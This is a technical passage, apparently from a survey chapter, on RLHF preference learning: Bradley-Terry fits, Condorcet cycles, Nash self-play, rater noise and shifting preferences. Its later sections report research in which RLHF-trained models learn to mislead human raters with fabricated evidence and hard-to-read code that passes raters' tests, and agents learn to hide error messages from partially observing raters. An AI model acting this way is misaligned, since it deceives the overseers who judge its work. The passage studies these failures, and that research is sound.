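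On-policy collection has therefore changed which model fits best, as well as how precisely it is estimated. A no-regret guarantee still holds throughout, because it compares the learner with the best single model on the pooled pairs, and that model changes as pairs accumulate. The best model's average log loss is 0.048 higher than that of the true probabilities when all pairs are equally common, and the two are equal when only A and B remain. The earlier bound on how much a reward model overrates its own policy's responses does not apply here, because it measures errors against true scores, and this population has no true scores.

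Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the developer wants. A policy that always writes A would win 60 percent of comparisons against one that always writes B, so the switch would look like a benefit of fresh data in a human evaluation by win rate. But 40 percent of raters rank A last, and none rank B last.

Drawing one response in each pair from the reference policy helps to limit over-scoring but doesn't restore the original target. If the trained policy wrote only A, the informative pairs would compare A with B and A with C equally often. The fit would reproduce both 60 percent figures exactly and give B and C the same score, although 90 percent of raters prefer B to C.

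### Borda count and hidden context

The first fit's preference for B follows a general rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another. In the example, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average, B wins 65 percent and C wins 25 percent. The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. For each response y,

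$$\sum_{y'\neq y} P(y\succ y') \;=\; \sum_{y'\neq y}\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)$$

The left side is the response's actual total of wins and the right side is the total that the scores predict. A higher score gives a higher predicted total, so the two rankings agree. The theorem assumes that all pairs are equally common, that the data are unlimited and that the model can give any response any score. (Its proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) leaves out of its restatement.)

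A language model samples some pairs more often than others, even in the first round. Each term in both sums is therefore weighted by its pair's frequency, and the ranking might not follow the Borda count. Refreshing the responses changes these weights every round.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mistakes in judgment, or the instruction the rater was following. In one part of the public HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one. When a reward model is trained on both parts, its input does not include which instruction applied.

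They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but greatly harms the students who need it. A comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to them, so a large group's mild preference can outweigh a small group's urgent need. Raters who understand how the fit combines their choices can also have reason to misreport their preferences.

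They propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A model trained this way on both parts of HH-RLHF detected responses on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Penalizing responses with a wide distribution then made the model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

### How badly one score fits people

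Recent datasets show plenty of disagreement among raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the PRISM data, from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about language models are subjective and depend on context. It also cites later work in which the raters' demographics and the handling of their disagreements changed what a model learned. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many people's ratings of alternative responses to the same open-ended queries. For some pairs, the raters split almost evenly across all the answer options.

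The Bradley-Terry model can fit such a split on a single pair by giving the two responses equal scores. The results for one pair therefore can't show whether raters find the responses equally good or fall into two camps with opposite views. The misfit appears only across several pairs. In the three-group example, the figures for A against B and A against C imply the wrong figure for B against C under the model.

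One such pattern is a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. This can happen even if each rater's ranking is consistent. For example, if three equal groups have the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, every majority in the cycle is two to one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, adds that cycles occur when different attributes decide different comparisons. A rater might choose by accuracy when one answer is clearly wrong and by style when both are correct.

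Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair of responses if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also considered at least three labelers who each draw a ranking at random, where some rankings may be more likely than others. The probability of at least one cycle then approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. With three responses, three labelers and all rankings equally likely, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 6 percent.

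This theorem is weaker evidence about real raters than it may seem. Random rankings allow a garbled answer to be somebody's favorite, whereas people mostly agree about very bad responses. A cycle among thousands of responses may also involve only a few that are almost equally good, in which case ignoring it would do little harm. But the absence of cycles does not guarantee a good fit. The three-group example has no cycles, and scores in the order A, B, C would agree with every majority, yet the fit to equally common pairs still puts B first.

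Predictive accuracy gives a more direct test. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites results in which Bradley-Terry reward models predict about 70 percent of choices, while models that read both responses together and predict the winner do clearly better. The second kind of model can represent cycles, but it can also compare details directly, so its advantage doesn't show how much of the Bradley-Terry models' error comes from cycles or divided groups.

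Automatic judges can have the same problem. A language model that chooses between responses can produce a cycle, but a reward model cannot, because it gives every response one score. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several orderings predict language models' choices better than one ordering with noise. Each choice may reflect a different ordering, so that many choices combined form a cycle.

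The survey also cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the distribution of preferences among different types of raters, and that this requires rankings of at least three responses. To see why, suppose that in the example 50 percent of raters instead rank the responses A, B, C, 30 percent B, C, A, 10 percent B, A, C and 10 percent C, A, B. Every comparison gives the same result as before (60, 60 and 90 percent), but now 30 percent of raters put A last instead of 40, and 10 percent put B last instead of none. A developer could tell the two populations apart by asking each rater about all three pairs and recording who gave which answers.

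### Model classes that are too narrow

Misfit can also occur even when people follow a single set of scores. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the models cannot represent the true scores or the best policy, assuming that every label follows the Bradley-Terry model and that data are unlimited. It compares DPO with two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it.

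| Can the reward model represent the true scores? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training finds the best available policy; DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; two-stage training may not |
| No | No, and both classes express the same scores | Both methods give the same policy; on-policy DPO can do better |

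If the reward class and the policy class both fit the preferences imperfectly, but in different ways, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues argue that, at a given size, the policy is more likely than the reward model to be inadequate. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a DPO policy has to encode at every token how the response is likely to turn out.

Their example for the last row has three responses, best, middle and worst, with true rewards of 24, 12 and 0. The model class cannot fit these rewards because it must score the worst response exactly halfway between the other two. It also limits the difference between the best and middle scores to 4. The reference policy generates each response equally often, and β = 1.

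The rewards are so far apart that the labels are almost certain. Comparing the best response with the middle one, or with the worst, pushes the best response's score up. Comparing the middle response with the worst pushes the best response's score down, because the model can place the middle response above the worst only by also placing it above the best. When all pairs are equally common, the fitted difference is about 1.5, and the policy produces the best response 59 percent of the time.

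Under on-policy sampling, the policy produces the middle response less and less often, so the pair the model must get wrong becomes rare. The difference then rises to its limit of 4. The policy produces the best response 87 percent of the time, and its KL-penalized reward rises from 15.6 to 20.3, compared with about 22.9 for a perfect policy. The fixed dataset is unlimited and contains all three responses, so neither label noise nor missing coverage can explain the gain from fresh data.

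In another example, fresh data bring no benefit. The class has the same flaw, but now two responses have a reward of 12 and the third has a reward of 0. The model must score the bad response halfway between the good ones. The best available policy strongly favors one good response and writes the bad one 12 percent of the time. DPO never reaches that policy, because the preferences for each good response over the bad one push the model in opposite directions. Its policy still gives all three responses equal probability, so it writes the bad one a third of the time. On-policy DPO ends with the same policy, even with a sampler designed to make its updates resemble reinforcement learning on the true reward.

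In small experiments, Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on safety prompts, using another GPT-2 model to supply the true scores. Two-stage training did better than on-policy DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but worse when they weakened the reward model instead. Both results match the theory, but they provide little evidence about human raters, because the scores came from a model and fitted the Bradley-Terry assumption by design.

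### Preferences without scores

A more radical option is to drop the score and work directly with P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a labeler prefers response y to response y′. These probabilities may form cycles. Training then becomes a game in which two policies compete to write the response the labeler prefers, each subject to the usual KL penalty. The equilibrium of this game is the Nash policy, which no other policy beats on average once the penalty is included.

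In the three-group example with a weak penalty, the Nash policy nearly always writes A, which beats both alternatives, so the 40 percent of raters who rank A last get it almost every time. In the cycle with two-to-one majorities, the policy writes each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the penalty vanishes, the Nash policy mixes responses exactly when no single response beats all the others. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does not help the minority in the three-group example, because A is a clear winner there.

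A fixed opponent would lead to a different result. Against a policy that writes all three responses equally often, B wins 60 percent of the time and A about 57 percent, counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. The best policy against that opponent therefore writes B, as the Bradley-Terry fit would suggest. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) criticizes an earlier method, IPO, for this reason. IPO trains against a fixed policy, so some third policy may beat the one it produces.

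Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, lets the policy play against itself. The simplest form of self-play would choose the best reply to the current policy in each round. In the cycle, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so the policy would go around forever. INPO uses online mirror descent, a no-regret method that also penalizes departures from the current policy. Its target for the next round is

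$$\pi_{n+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_n(y)^{\,1-\beta/\eta}\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y)^{\,\beta/\eta}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi_n)}{\eta}\right)$$

P(y ≻ π_n) is the chance that y beats a response from the current policy, and η sets how strongly the method keeps the next policy near the current one. Estimating that chance for each response would take many labels. Zhang and colleagues show that minimizing a squared-error loss on ordinary labeled pairs leads to the same target if both responses came from the current policy. In the three-group example, B is more likely than A to beat the current policy's response while C makes up more than 25 percent of the policy's responses, and A is more likely to once C falls below that share. Self-play thus goes through the same reversal as the Bradley-Terry fit, but it has a definite endpoint that doesn't depend on the starting mixture.

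Regret has a more useful meaning in this game than in fitting labels. Leave out the KL penalty and let the loss in round n be the rate at which a policy loses to π_n. Each π_n wins half the time against itself. If π̄ picks one of the N policies at random for each response, then for any policy π

$$P(\pi\succ\bar\pi)-\frac12\;=\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[P(\pi\succ\pi_n)-P(\pi_n\succ\pi_n)\Big]\;\le\;\gamma_N$$

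where γ_N is the average regret. With an average regret of 0.02, no policy can beat the mixture more than 52 percent of the time. This is a statement about the quality of responses, as the labelers judge them, and it needs neither true scores nor the Bradley-Terry model.

For INPO's exact updates, the bound on average regret falls as 1/√N. Because of the KL penalty, the last policy also converges, so a developer doesn't need to keep earlier policies. Its KL divergence from the Nash policy is at most 32/(β²(N + 1)) in the most favorable case. With β = 0.1, this bound is 800 after three rounds, the number used in the experiments, and takes about 3,200 rounds to fall to 1.

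Those experiments started from a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on demonstrations. In each round, the current policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and a judge picked the best and the worst. One judge was a Bradley-Terry reward model, and the other compared responses in pairs in a knockout tournament, using 11 comparisons per prompt. The scores are win rates, corrected for length on AlpacaEval.

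| Method | Judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO | Pairwise | 42.6 | 37.8 |

INPO beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard even with the reward model, whose preferences cannot form a cycle, so much of INPO's advantage must come from how it updates the policy. Replacing the reward model with the pairwise judge added another 5.0 and 3.1 points. Zhang and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that general preferences are important, but the pairwise judge may simply be more accurate.

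INPO also keeps several of the assumptions it might seem to remove. The policy class must contain the target of every update, which is another form of realizability. The log-ratio between each policy and the reference policy must stay within a fixed limit. The theorems assume exact updates, and Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of a finite number of labels to future work. Most importantly, P must be the same in every round. It may average over people who disagree, but the mixture of people and their preferences must not change.

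## When raters err or disagree with themselves

In the three-group example, every rater was perfectly consistent, but no single set of scores fitted them all. Real raters also misread responses, choose too quickly, or judge the same pair differently a few days later. Mistakes that are unrelated to what the responses contain only slow learning down, but a no-regret learner will learn mistakes that depend on the content, such as trusting any answer that sounds confident.

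### The cost of random error

Suppose each pair has a right answer, and a rater gives it with probability q whatever the responses contain. Two such raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability a = q² + (1 − q)², which rearranges to

$$2a-1=(2q-1)^2$$

A developer can therefore estimate how often raters are right without knowing a single right answer.

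The same quantity gives the cost in labels. If error-free labels would favor a response with probability P, the actual labels favor it with probability

$$\tilde P=\frac12+(2q-1)\Big(P-\frac12\Big)$$

Mistakes multiply the preference rate's distance from an even split by 2q − 1, while the random scatter of the labels stays about the same. Scatter in an average of n labels falls as 1/√n, so offsetting the weaker signal takes 1/(2q − 1)² = 1/(2a − 1) times as many labels. Agreement of 73 percent gives a q of about 0.84 and requires 2.2 times as many labels, while agreement of 63 percent gives a q of 0.755 and requires 3.8 times as many. The number rises steeply as labels approach chance. Reversing 30 percent of labels at random multiplies it by about 6, and reversing 45 percent multiplies it by 100, which fits the collapse of iterative DPO at that level in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

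This factor is accurate for close pairs and too low for lopsided ones. With q = 0.84, no response can win more than 84 percent of its comparisons, so score leads of 3 and 4 produce nearly the same labels. Estimating a lead of 3 then takes about 7.4 times as many labels as it would without mistakes. Mistakes also compress the fitted scores, so a true lead of 3 appears as 1.4 and a true lead of 1 as 0.65. A developer who knows the error rate can build it into the predicted probabilities and recover the true differences.

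The regret bound still holds when raters err or disagree with themselves, because it holds for any labels. The best model in hindsight has a higher loss, since no model can predict mistakes unrelated to the content.

### How often raters agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reported that the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues (2022) instead measured agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. It was about 63 percent on roughly 320 comparisons, which the team suspected were unusually hard.

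In one of the larger recent measurements, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured whether people agree with themselves, which is measured less often. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of responses to their own past queries again, without seeing their earlier choices.

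| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied q | Labels needed, compared with error-free raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Training raters with one another | 72.6% | 0.84 | 2.2 times |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Unscreened raters with one another | 77.3% | 0.87 | 1.8 times |
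| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.755 | 3.8 times |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Experts with one another | 71.4% | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Each rater with their own earlier choice | 68.0% | 0.80 | 2.8 times |

The figure for Bai and colleagues assumes that researchers and crowdworkers were equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90 percent of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right only 66 percent, and the factor would be about 9.5.

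*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound on how well any model can predict these labels. If the raters' errors are random, the bound is higher, because a model that was always right could match 83 percent of the labels. Two raters can disagree because either one erred, but this model would disagree with a rater only when that rater erred.

Many papers report a statistic such as Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance. If raters choose each of two options equally often, κ equals 2a − 1, where a is the rate of agreement, and the number of labels needed is multiplied by 1/κ. The research reports on law and regulation (κ = 0.503) therefore needed about 2.0 times as many labels, and those on the arts (κ = 0.348) about 2.9 times as many.

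This conversion can mislead, because two people with different tastes disagree even if neither makes a mistake. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked raters to compare texts from reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts. A similar statistic, Krippendorff's α, was only 0.07. If random error were the cause, 14 times as many labels would be needed. But one rater favored the reasoning models 70 to 80 percent of the time on most criteria, while another usually preferred the non-reasoning models. Separate regressions for each rater suggested that the raters weighted the same criteria differently. This is the stable disagreement described in the previous section, which more labels do not resolve.

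Repeated judgments by the same person avoid this confusion, since someone with fixed tastes would give the same answer twice. The 68 percent in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore points to real inconsistency, although not every change was a reversal, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time. Participants repeated 73.9 percent of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6 percent of those they had called "slightly better". By the formula, a slight preference carries about a third as much information as a strong one, but this ratio is very uncertain because there were only 29 slight preferences.

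Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated judgments in two datasets where people score items instead of choosing between responses. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a standard greeting, on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In 20 percent of the PRISM cases, scores for identical or nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, scores for similar requests differed that much in 36 percent of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these people had no opinion to measure and answered because the task required an answer.

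They also found that the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. This is evidence against purely random error, but part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

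### Why fresh pairs can be harder to judge

On-policy pairs come from a single policy, and training makes that policy's responses more alike. Stiennon and colleagues measured how this affects agreement among the researchers themselves. They agreed about 80 percent of the time when one summary came from a person and the other from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, but only about 65 percent when both came from the same policy after reinforcement learning. The formula gives factors of 1.7 and 3.3, so a label on a pair from the same policy was worth about half as much.

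*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed on 55.0 percent of comparisons between research reports, counting it as disagreement when one expert called a tie and another chose a winner. Agreement was substantially higher for three systems of clearly different quality. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model became less accurate when both responses had high scores. They suggest three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, there are too few examples of them, and their scores lie closer together. Fresh data can fix only the shortage of examples.

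Some of the apparent disagreement between raters is indifference. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) used five raters to judge 120 pairs of answers, after dropping a sixth who agreed less with the others. In 63 percent of the disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked an answer. When both picked an answer, κ averaged 0.68, which means learning would need only 1.5 times as many labels as it would with error-free raters. An interface that forces a choice would turn many of those ties into random choices.

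Close pairs are still useful, however, because an even split of labels is good evidence that two responses deserve equal scores. Ranking them wrongly also does little harm. A more serious concern is that the rater's habits have more influence on the comparison as the real difference shrinks. Suppose a rater unknowingly gives longer responses an extra half point. A shorter response that is better by 2 points still wins 82 percent of the time. If it is better by only 0.2 points, it wins 43 percent of the time, and collecting more labels makes the learner more certain of the wrong ranking.

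### Errors that follow the content

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long, were assertive, or agreed with the user. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work.

Write b(x, y) for the amount by which raters overrate a response. A reward model fitted to unlimited labels converges on r + b instead of the true reward r, and the policy trained on it becomes

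$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^*(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{b(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π* is the best policy for the true reward. The KL penalty determines how strongly the error affects the policy. With β = 0.1, overrating a response by half a point makes it about 150 times as likely relative to a response that raters score correctly.

Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 60 percent of the time, a plainly wrong one 39 percent of the time and a confidently wrong one 1 percent of the time. A correct answer is worth 1 and either kind of wrong answer is worth 0, but raters score the confidently wrong answer at 1.5.

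| Policy | Correct | Plainly wrong | Confidently wrong | Average score by the raters' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.62 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 88% | 8% | 4% | 0.94 |
| Trained, β = 0.25 | 88% | 1% | 11% | 1.04 |
| Trained, β = 0.1 | 29% | under 0.01% | 71% | 1.36 |

Weakening the penalty raises the raters' score every time, but once β reaches 0.1, most answers are wrong. The learner still has no regret because it predicts the labels as well as possible.

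On-policy sampling makes the effect of rater errors worse. Fresh comparisons expose the mistake when a reward model overrates a response that raters dislike, but they reinforce it when the raters overrate the response too. The reward model also learns the raters' error sooner from on-policy pairs. Only about 2 percent of pairs from the reference policy compare a confidently wrong answer with another kind of answer, too few for a small dataset to show the raters' habit clearly. The share is 19 percent in pairs from the trained policy with β = 0.25.

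High agreement among raters does not show that they are right, because a shared habit also raises agreement. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 pairs, while language models acting as judges agreed with one another on more than 90 percent. The models may agree more just because they share the same errors. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language-model judge and several reward models predicted users' clear preferences only about 59 percent of the time. They chose answers that drew on the user's personal history much more often than the users did. Replacing people with such a judge may reduce random error but add systematic error.

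### Models that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary preference training leads models to exploit human weaknesses. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers had the correct answers to the questions and extensive tests for the programs, so they could check whether the outputs people approved were correct.

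They trained a seven-billion-parameter model for each task using PPO. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

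35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
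|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, the raters were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

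The trained models had learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue for wrong answers without contradicting themselves. Their programs were harder to read, so the raters had to rely on tests, and wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3 percent, yet only the trained model's program passed the rater's own checks.

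As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models using true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from flaws in the reward rather than from the optimization itself.

Wen and colleagues fixed each reward before training, so they did not test fresh human labels directly. A second round of labeling might have corrected errors that only the reward model made. But on the questions, people were by then accepting 65 to 70 percent of wrong answers in the comparison set. The same people under the same time limits would have rewarded many of those answers again. More time or expertise might change this, but the experiment varied neither.

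### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater can reason carefully and still be wrong for lack of information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes raters who see only part of what a model did, such as a log of its actions. The rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers the episode with the higher expected reward under that belief. With unlimited labels, training then maximizes J_obs, how good the policy's behavior looks to the rater, instead of its true expected reward J.

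For any policy π, let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the rater overestimates its episodes, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. By definition,

$$J_{\rm obs}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi)$$

If no policy both looks best and is best, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the one that is best, so J_obs − J is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, where the policy sacrifices real performance to make a good impression. Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and the analysis extends to DPO.

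In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. When the log contains no record of the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attempts succeed, and that a success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. A rater who sees no record and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent hid a failure values the outcome at −0.5. Attempting the installation with errors hidden then appears to be worth 2.75 on average, and attempting it with errors visible 1. The true average with errors hidden is 0.5. The agent learns to hide errors unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 80 percent.

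Raters can also err by being too suspicious. For example, a successful installation prints no message by default. A rater who assumes from the silence that the agent never attempted the installation teaches it to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

Labeling more fresh episodes does not help while the rater's beliefs stay the same, because a silent log looks the same in every round. If raters learned from experience to distrust silent logs, their labels would improve but would no longer follow one fixed rule.

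A developer who knows what raters believe when they see each observation can account for those beliefs in the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four small cases. Ordinary training failed in all four, and the corrected version found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the remaining case, several reward functions fitted the labels equally well, and the learner picked a bad one. Specifying what each person believes would be very difficult for real tasks.

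### Getting better labels

Asking several people about each pair reduces random error. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, raters agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. Taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, it would have risen to 78 percent, so most of their errors seem to have been independent.

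A majority vote is still an inefficient way to use labels. By the formula, a majority of three raters carries about 1.6 times as much information as one label, but single labels on three different pairs carry 3 times as much. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair, and found that dropping low-confidence labels made the reward model worse. Voting also doesn't correct errors that most raters share. If 60 percent of raters prefer the wrong response to a given pair, the majority of three prefers it 65 percent of the time.

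Clearer questions also help. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65 percent of the time when asked for a single overall preference, but 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety when asked about each separately. The factor by which rater noise multiplies the number of labels needed falls from 4.3 to 2.6 for helpfulness and 3.0 for safety, although each pair now needs two labels.

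Researchers have proposed assisted evaluation to help raters find errors they cannot spot on their own. In these proposals, a language model criticizes a response, generates tests for a program, breaks the task into parts or debates another model in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues point out that most of these methods have not been tested on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters here.

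### Correcting responses instead of ranking them

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) proposes using comparisons to refine the demonstrations a model is trained on. The paper studies training when both demonstrations and comparisons are unreliable. The researchers took both from a small language model and used them to train a larger one on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Several rounds of DPO on fresh samples brought little or no improvement over fine-tuning on the demonstrations, and sometimes made the model worse. On the mathematics task, DPO worked again when the researchers replaced the small model's comparisons with ones based on the correct answers.

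A small penalty β worked best when the labels were correct. When they were unreliable, a small β led the policy to exploit the labeler's errors, as in the example with confident answers, and only a large β improved the policy at all. But a large β also kept the policy from moving far enough to unlearn the mistakes it had picked up from its demonstrations.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the demonstrations. The developer splits the demonstrations in half, trains one model on each half, and has each model write new responses to the prompts it has not seen. The labeler compares each new response with the existing one. New responses that win replace the old ones, up to 15 percent of the dataset per round. The developer then fine-tunes a new model from scratch. The data improve as long as the labeler picks the better response more than half the time,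 and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't magnify the difference between two responses as DPO can. The method beat DPO in all four settings they tried.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people, who had a minute or two to write each demonstration and up to a minute to judge each pair. Over two rounds of 1,000 comparisons each, refinement again did better, and DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly and then stalled. The results most resembled the simulations with unreliable demonstrations but sound comparisons, so hurried people apparently judged these simple tasks fairly well. This supports refinement when demonstrations are poor, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when raters are misled. A rater who prefers confident errors would also introduce those errors into the dataset, though more slowly.

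### Guarantees for corrupted labels

Theorists have also studied how much damage bad labels can do in the worst case. They let an adversary corrupt a share ε of the data in any way and look for methods whose error stays small. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) applies such a model to fixed preference data because the model allows for corruption both when the data are generated and when they are collected. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) observes that earlier robust methods for fixed data mostly addressed random noise, and proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of deliberately reversed labels.

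In these results, some error remains no matter how much data the developer collects. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes earlier bounds proportional to ε, the corrupted share of the data, and others, under different coverage assumptions, proportional to √ε. Cutting ε from 4 percent to 1 percent divides the first kind of bound by four and the second by two.

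Such bounds suit a dataset in which a few people have tampered with the labels. They suit systematic human error less well, because on-policy sampling changes how much of the data the error affects. In the example with confident answers, the raters' habit distorts about 2 percent of the pairs from the reference policy, 19 percent from the trained policy with β = 0.25, and 41 percent from the one with β = 0.1. A guarantee based on the 2 percent figure would no longer apply once the policy began to produce the answers that raters misjudge.

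## When preferences change between rounds

The raters in the previous section made the same kinds of mistakes in every round. But collecting comparisons in rounds can take weeks or months, and the labeling rule may change in that time. A regret bound still holds when it does, because the theory lets an adversary choose each round's loss. The bound doesn't guarantee that the learner adapts to changing preferences, however, because regret compares the learner with one fixed choice, and every fixed choice may be poor when preferences change.

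### Zero regret and half the comparisons lost

Suppose raters compare response A with response B once per round. They prefer A 80 percent of the time for ten rounds, then only 20 percent of the time for the next ten. A policy that always writes A wins half of its comparisons over the twenty rounds. Always writing B would also win half, so always writing A has no regret. A policy that switched to B when the raters did would win 80 percent. It would lose 4 comparisons and the best fixed choice would lose 10, so its regret would be −6.

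Refitting to all the labels so far does no better than always writing A, because the early rounds keep A ahead in the pool until ten rounds after the preference changes, when the two responses tie. A learner that fits only the last five rounds switches to B three rounds after the change.

Dynamic regret measures what ordinary regret misses here. It compares the learner with the best choice in each round, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Online Learning with Continuous Variations*, define it:

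$$\mathrm{DynamicRegret}_N=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(x_n)-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_x \ell_n(x)$$

Always writing A loses 10 comparisons on average, while switching when the preference changes loses 4, so always writing A has a dynamic regret of 6. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) uses a more extreme version in which A wins every comparison in the first half and B wins every one in the second. A policy that never switches then has almost no ordinary regret, but its dynamic regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

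### How much change a learner can follow

No learner can keep dynamic regret low against unlimited change, since an adversary could reverse the preferences every round. Bounds therefore depend on a variation budget, the total amount by which preferences move:

$$V=\sum_{n=2}^{N}\max_{a,b}\big|P_n(a\succ b)-P_{n-1}(a\succ b)\big|$$

In the example, V is 0.6, all of it from the single switch.

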